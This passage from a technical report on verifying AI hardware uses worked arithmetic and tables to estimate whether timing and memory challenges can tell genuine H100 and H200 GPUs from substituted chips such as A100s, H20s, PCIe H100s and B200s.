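A time limit for a whole fleet makes this worse because it must allow for the slowest genuine chips. If a typical chip finishes 5% before the limit, it has 145 milliseconds to spare. In that time, a signal can travel through 14,500 kilometres of fibre and back, while the greatest distance between any two places on Earth is about 20,000 kilometres.

The short ping that measures distance therefore needs its own tight limit. Each millisecond of uncertainty in the ping corresponds to about 100 kilometres of fibre. Something else, such as a key that nobody has copied, has to show that the same chip answered both the ping and the long challenge.

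## Worked comparisons for specific chips

A challenge of 7,200 trillion operations takes ten seconds on an H100 that achieves 720 trillion per second. For a fixed challenge, a time limit sets a minimum speed. A limit of 14.1 seconds, for example, requires 511 trillion operations per second. The genuine chip and the impostor do the same work, so the margin is the speed of the slowest acceptable genuine chip divided by the speed of the fastest impostor.

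Another way to express the margin is the smallest number of impostor chips whose combined speed exceeds the minimum. This number also gives a rough idea of what the substitution would cost.

The arithmetic comparisons use two limits for the H100:

- **The field limit** accepts an H100 whose clock averages 945 MHz, the slowest mean clock that Golden and colleagues recorded in Meta's fleet.
- **The controlled limit** applies when the operator follows the test protocol and each chip has its own baseline. No baseline may be slower than that of an H100 at 1,200 MHz, the speed Golden and colleagues chose for a degraded GPU. Slower chips go for repair.

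The controlled margin has to be calculated at 1,200 MHz because an adversary would replace the slowest chips the rules allow. Unless a measurement is mentioned, the speeds are manufacturers' ratings and the margins are estimates based on them.

### H100 against A100

The H100 SXM has 132 streaming multiprocessors, each doing 4,096 16-bit operations per clock tick. Its speed at the field limit is

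132 × 4,096 × 945 million = 511 trillion operations per second

A test in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* supports this formula. While an H100 repeatedly multiplied 16,384 by 16,384 matrices, its clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz. At that average, the formula gives 731 trillion operations per second, within 2% of the 720 trillion that Patel and colleagues measured on other H100s.

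Some of those operations are wasted because kernels pad matrices to fill fixed-size tiles. For well-aligned matrices of at least 4,096 by 4,096, the same paper found that padding added 2 to 3% on average and about 9% at most. In the worst case, the slow H100 would therefore do 469 trillion useful operations per second.

The A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) measured its matrix instructions at over 95% of that peak, so an adversary with excellent code could come close to it. In the same tests the RTX 4090, a gaming card, exceeded its official peak, probably by running faster than the clock speed its rating assumes. The A100 can't exceed its rating this way, because the rating already assumes its maximum clock.

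The margin is 511/312, or about 1.6, falling to 1.5 with the worst padding. The slow H100 finishes the challenge in 14.1 to 15.4 seconds and the A100 needs at least 23.1 seconds, so a limit of 18 seconds leaves room on both sides.

Measured speeds widen the gap. *gpu_benchmark*, by the GitHub user mag-, searched for the matrix shape on which each GPU ran fastest and took the median of 100 repeats. The A100 SXM reached 268 trillion operations per second and the H100 SXM 821 trillion. Each of the H100's multiplications took less than a millisecond, so the chip may not sustain that speed for ten seconds. The margin at the field limit is 1.9 against an A100 running at 268 trillion operations per second.

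The 945 MHz figure comes from ordinary jobs, and the same chip might run slower during heavy multiplication. But its clock would have to fall to 577 MHz before an A100 at its rated peak could match it, or to about 630 MHz with the worst padding. The overheated H100 that a blogger rented did fall below 577 MHz, and a chip in that state needs better cooling before anyone tests it.

At the controlled limit, the slowest acceptable H100 does 649 trillion operations per second and the margin rises to 2.1. A single limit for the whole fleet is already enough to tell an H100 from one A100, so per-chip baselines would add work for little benefit.

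### H100 against several A100s

Two A100s are rated at a combined 624 trillion operations per second. If they can divide the work evenly, they beat the field limit. The table shows the effect of tighter limits.

| Limit set for an H100 at | Minimum speed (trillion per second) | Time limit | A100s needed | Genuine H100s that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 945 MHz | 511 | 14.1 s | 2 | Few, mostly overheated |
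| 1,200 MHz | 649 | 11.1 s | 3 | Degraded chips |
| 1,500 MHz | 811 | 8.9 s | 3 | Nearly all |

The number of A100s needed rises only when the minimum speed passes a multiple of 312 trillion operations per second, which happens at H100 clock speeds of 577, 1,154 and 1,731 MHz. Raising the limit from 1,200 to 1,500 MHz therefore doesn't change the number needed if the A100s run at their rated speed.

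A minimum of 811 trillion would also fail nearly every genuine chip, including the H100s that achieved 720 and 731 trillion. If 731 trillion is typical and H100s vary as much as the V100s in the five-cluster study, which had a standard deviation of about 1.5%, a chip would have to be more than six standard deviations faster than a typical one to pass. Even if the 14% variation in Meta's tests describes the same kind of range, fewer than one chip in a thousand would pass. Counting the chips in Meta's fleet that averaged above 1,500 MHz would give a much lower estimate of failures, but many of those chips were probably running lighter programs.

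Three A100s generally cost more than the H100 they free up. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the price of an A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 and that of an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. Two A100s therefore cost about as much as one H100, while three cost $30,000 to $45,000. An adversary who already owns idle A100s, or can sell a smuggled H100 at a premium, might still make the exchange.

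At the controlled limit, the margin against two A100s is only 1.04 based on their rated speeds. The fastest measured A100 multiplication cited earlier ran at 286 trillion operations per second, and two chips at that speed would leave a margin of 1.13. A margin this small needs a direct test with the best code available. Forcing the two chips to exchange data would widen the margin only somewhat, because NVLink is fast.

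Using 8-bit floating-point numbers should help more. The H100 has matrix units for them, on which Patel and colleagues measured about 1,280 trillion operations per second. The A100 has none, so it would have to convert the numbers to 16 bits and could do at most 312 trillion. The matrices must use the format's full range, because otherwise the A100 could use its faster 8-bit integer units. If the H100's speed falls in proportion to its clock, it would do about 1,140 trillion at 1,200 MHz, and an adversary would need four A100s to match it.

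### H100 SXM against H100 PCIe

Judged by ratings alone, multiplication offers no margin over the PCIe version of the H100, whose 756 trillion operations per second exceeds both limits.

Measured speeds are more encouraging, because the PCIe card's 350-watt limit keeps it well below its rating. mag- measured 500 trillion. Liu and colleagues gained 6.6% with better kernels on the H100 NVL, a similar card, and the same gain here would give 533 trillion. The margin at that speed would be 0.96 at the field limit and 1.22 at the controlled limit.

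An adversary would also choose a fast card. Rented PCIe H100s differed in compute performance by up to 34.5%, and a card 20% faster than the one assumed here would reduce the controlled margin to 1.01. A verifier would have to time many PCIe cards before relying on multiplication timings.

Memory bandwidth separates the SXM and PCIe versions of the H100 better. The SXM version is rated at 3.35 terabytes per second and the PCIe version at 2.0. Manjunath and Ramachandra achieved at least 91% of the rated bandwidth on their H100s. An SXM chip at that level reads 3.05 terabytes per second, which leaves a 1.5-fold margin over a PCIe card running at its full rating. Two PCIe cards would pass as an SXM chip if they could read separate parts of the data.

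The chip register has to record each chip's exact memory version. The H100s that Ujeniya and colleagues tested have a 700-watt limit, like the SXM version in the other comparisons, but their older type of memory delivers only 2.41 terabytes per second. At 91% of that bandwidth, their margin over a PCIe card would be 1.1. A verifier who applied the ordinary SXM limit to these chips would reject all of them.

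Controlled conditions matter greatly for the memory test. If H100 SXMs in rented servers varied as much as rented H200s, the margin could fall to between 1.04 and 1.21. Per-chip baselines matter less, because memory bandwidth varies little between chips in a well-run cluster.

### H200 against H100

Timing multiplications cannot distinguish an H200 from an H100, which may even be slightly faster. In Ujeniya and colleagues' double-precision multiplication tests, the H100 slightly outperformed the H200 at equal power limits because the H200's memory draws more power, leaving less for arithmetic.

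The H200's rated memory bandwidth is 1.43 times the H100's. Whether that leaves a usable margin depends on what the 38% difference among rented H200s means. The table assumes the fastest H200 reaches its rated 4.8 terabytes per second.

| Meaning of the 38% | Slowest H200 (TB/s) | Margin over an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| The slowest is 38% below the fastest | 2.98 | 0.89 |
| The full range is 38% of the midpoint | 3.27 | 0.98 |
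| The fastest is 38% above the slowest | 3.48 | 1.04 |
| The difference comes from the servers, not the chips | 4.8 | 1.43 |

The last reading is probably close to correct under controlled conditions. *ClusterBench* found almost no difference between H200s in its streaming tests, and repeated runs on a single component stayed within 1% across all its benchmarks. If the H200 reaches 91% of its rated bandwidth and the adversary's H100 reaches 94%, the margin is still 1.39.

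On rented servers without such controls, the margin ranges from zero to 4%. Per-chip baselines would not fix this, because an H200 registered at 3.48 terabytes per second would get a limit that a good H100 could nearly meet. The verifier should investigate any H200 that registers well below 4 terabytes per second.

Memory capacity gives a much wider margin. Suppose the verifier fills an H200 with 120 gigabytes of random data and later asks for a hash that requires reading all of it. Even the slowest H200 in the table reads the data in about 40 milliseconds. A single H100 can hold at most 80 gigabytes and has to fetch the other 40 from the server. At 56 gigabytes per second, the fastest transfer measured between RTX 5090s, the fetch takes 0.7 seconds. That is about 18 times as long as the H200's read, so the meaning of the 38% no longer matters.

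The data must not be generated from a short seed, or the H100 could regenerate the part it has no room to store. Sending 120 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes 96 seconds per chip, or 11 days for 10,000 chips, so this test suits spot checks better. Two H100s could pass together because they have 160 gigabytes of memory between them. But they would cost $50,000 to $60,000, while *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists the H200 at $30,000 to $35,000.

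### H100 against H20

The H20 is rated at 148 trillion operations per second for 16-bit multiplication, so the margin is 3.5 at the field limit and 4.4 at the controlled limit. An adversary would need four H20s to beat the field limit and five to beat the controlled limit. H20s cost about $12,000 each, so even four would cost much more than an H100.

Measurements on real H20s support these figures. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Yihua Liu, 2026) reports that a cluster of 16 reached 89% of the rated 8-bit speed, or about 263 trillion operations per second per chip. Patel and colleagues measured 1,280 trillion on the H100, which is 4.9 times as fast.

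The order reverses in a memory test. The H20 is rated at 4.0 terabytes per second, so an H100 reading at 3.05 would have a margin of only 0.76. Yihua Liu measured 3.24 terabytes per second on the H20, or 81% of its rating, using a simple copying program. Even at that speed, the H20 would finish before the H100.

A challenge can fall between these extremes, depending on how many operations it performs for each byte it reads from main memory. If arithmetic and reading overlap perfectly, each chip takes as long as the slower of the two. The H100 and H20 then tie when

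operations per byte / 148 trillion = 1 / 3.35 trillion

The left side is the time the H20 spends on arithmetic for each byte, and the right side is the time the H100 spends reading it. The two are equal at 44 operations per byte, and the H20 is faster below that. Above it, the H100's margin grows in proportion to the number of operations per byte until 295, where arithmetic becomes the H100's bottleneck and the margin levels off at a factor of 6.7.

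Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 1,365 operations per byte, well beyond that point. Generating text for one user with a language model takes only a few operations per byte. A verifier who chose text generation as a realistic challenge for the H100 would let the H20 pass.

Per-chip baselines and controlled conditions don't change the conclusion, because multiplication already has a wide margin and an H100 would be too slow at memory reads even if its timing never varied.

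### A newer chip in place of an older one

A B200 running at 1,672 trillion operations per second, the fastest rate Yadav and colleagues measured, would finish the ten-second challenge in 4.3 seconds. The margin for a typical H100 is 0.43, and no baseline or test condition can raise it above 1.

A tight time limit still helps because it restricts how many H100s one B200 can imitate at once. Under the field limit of 14.1 seconds, the B200 could answer three simultaneous challenges one after another in 12.9 seconds. Under the controlled limit of 11.1 seconds, it could answer only two.

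Replacing two H100s with one B200 could be profitable. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists the B200 at $30,000 to $40,000, while two H100s cost $50,000 to $60,000. The B200 is therefore a plausible impostor wherever an adversary can buy it, though export controls may make it harder to obtain than the H100s.

A memory requirement can prevent some of these substitutions. If each of two H200s must hold 100 gigabytes of random data throughout the test, a B200 with 180 gigabytes cannot hold both sets. Two H100s hold at most 160 gigabytes between them, so a memory requirement cannot stop a B200 from imitating them.

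Double precision might be an exception to the rule that newer chips always pass. *EmuGEMM* (2026) rates a GH200, which contains an H100-generation GPU, at 67 trillion double-precision operations per second and a B200 at 40 trillion. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* likewise puts the H100's double-precision matrix rating at 1.67 times the GB200's.

The H100's real double-precision advantage over the B200 is smaller than their ratings suggest. Ujeniya and colleagues found that double-precision multiplication pushed the H100 to its power limit, so the chip cannot hold the 1,980 MHz that its rating assumes. At 1,182 MHz it would only match the B200's rated speed. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* also shows that double-precision ratings can be misleading. Scaling from the GB200 to the H100 by their ratings predicted a ratio of 1.34 between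 the run times of two programs, but the measured ratio was 1.07.

The B200 could also avoid its slow double-precision units by using 8-bit integer arithmetic. A double-precision number has 53 significant bits, which fit into eight signed 8-bit integers. Multiplying two such numbers takes 64 integer multiplications, one for each pair of parts. At the 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second that *EmuGEMM* lists for the B200, this would give 70 trillion double-precision operations per second before overheads, slightly more than the H100's rating. Leaving out the least significant products would make it faster.

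A verifier could require results to be rounded exactly as the H100's double-precision units round them, which emulation would not normally reproduce. This might leave a small margin for H100s running well above 1,182 MHz, but only a direct test could show whether it does.

### Verdicts

The table combines ratings with separate measurements of each chip, so its margins are estimates, not results of side-by-side challenges. The second-to-last column gives the number of impostors needed under controlled conditions.

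| Genuine chip and impostor | Challenge | Margin in the field | Margin under controlled conditions | Impostors needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, one A100 | 16-bit multiplication | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3 | Usable with one limit for the fleet |
| H100 SXM, two A100s | 16-bit multiplication | 0.82 | 1.04–1.13 | 3 | Too thin without a direct test |
| H100 SXM, H100 PCIe | 16-bit multiplication | 0.96 | 1.0–1.2 | 2 | Uncertain |
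| H100 SXM, H100 PCIe | Memory reads | 1.04–1.21 | 1.5 | 2 | Usable under controlled conditions |
| H200, H100 | 16-bit multiplication | Below 1 | About 1 at best | 1 | No margin |
| H200, H100 | Memory reads | 0.89–1.04 | 1.4 | 2 | Usable under controlled conditions |
| H200, H100 | Reading 120 GB of stored data | About 18 | Over 18 | 2 | Usable for spot checks |
| H100 SXM, H20 | 16-bit multiplication | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 | Usable with one limit for the fleet |
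| H100 SXM, H20 | Memory reads | Below 0.8 | About 0.8 | 1 | No margin |
| H100 SXM, B200 | 16-bit multiplication | 0.31 | 0.39 | 1 for every 2 H100s | No margin |
| H100 SXM, B200 | Double precision, exact rounding | 0.8 | About 1.0 | 1 or 2 | Unproven |
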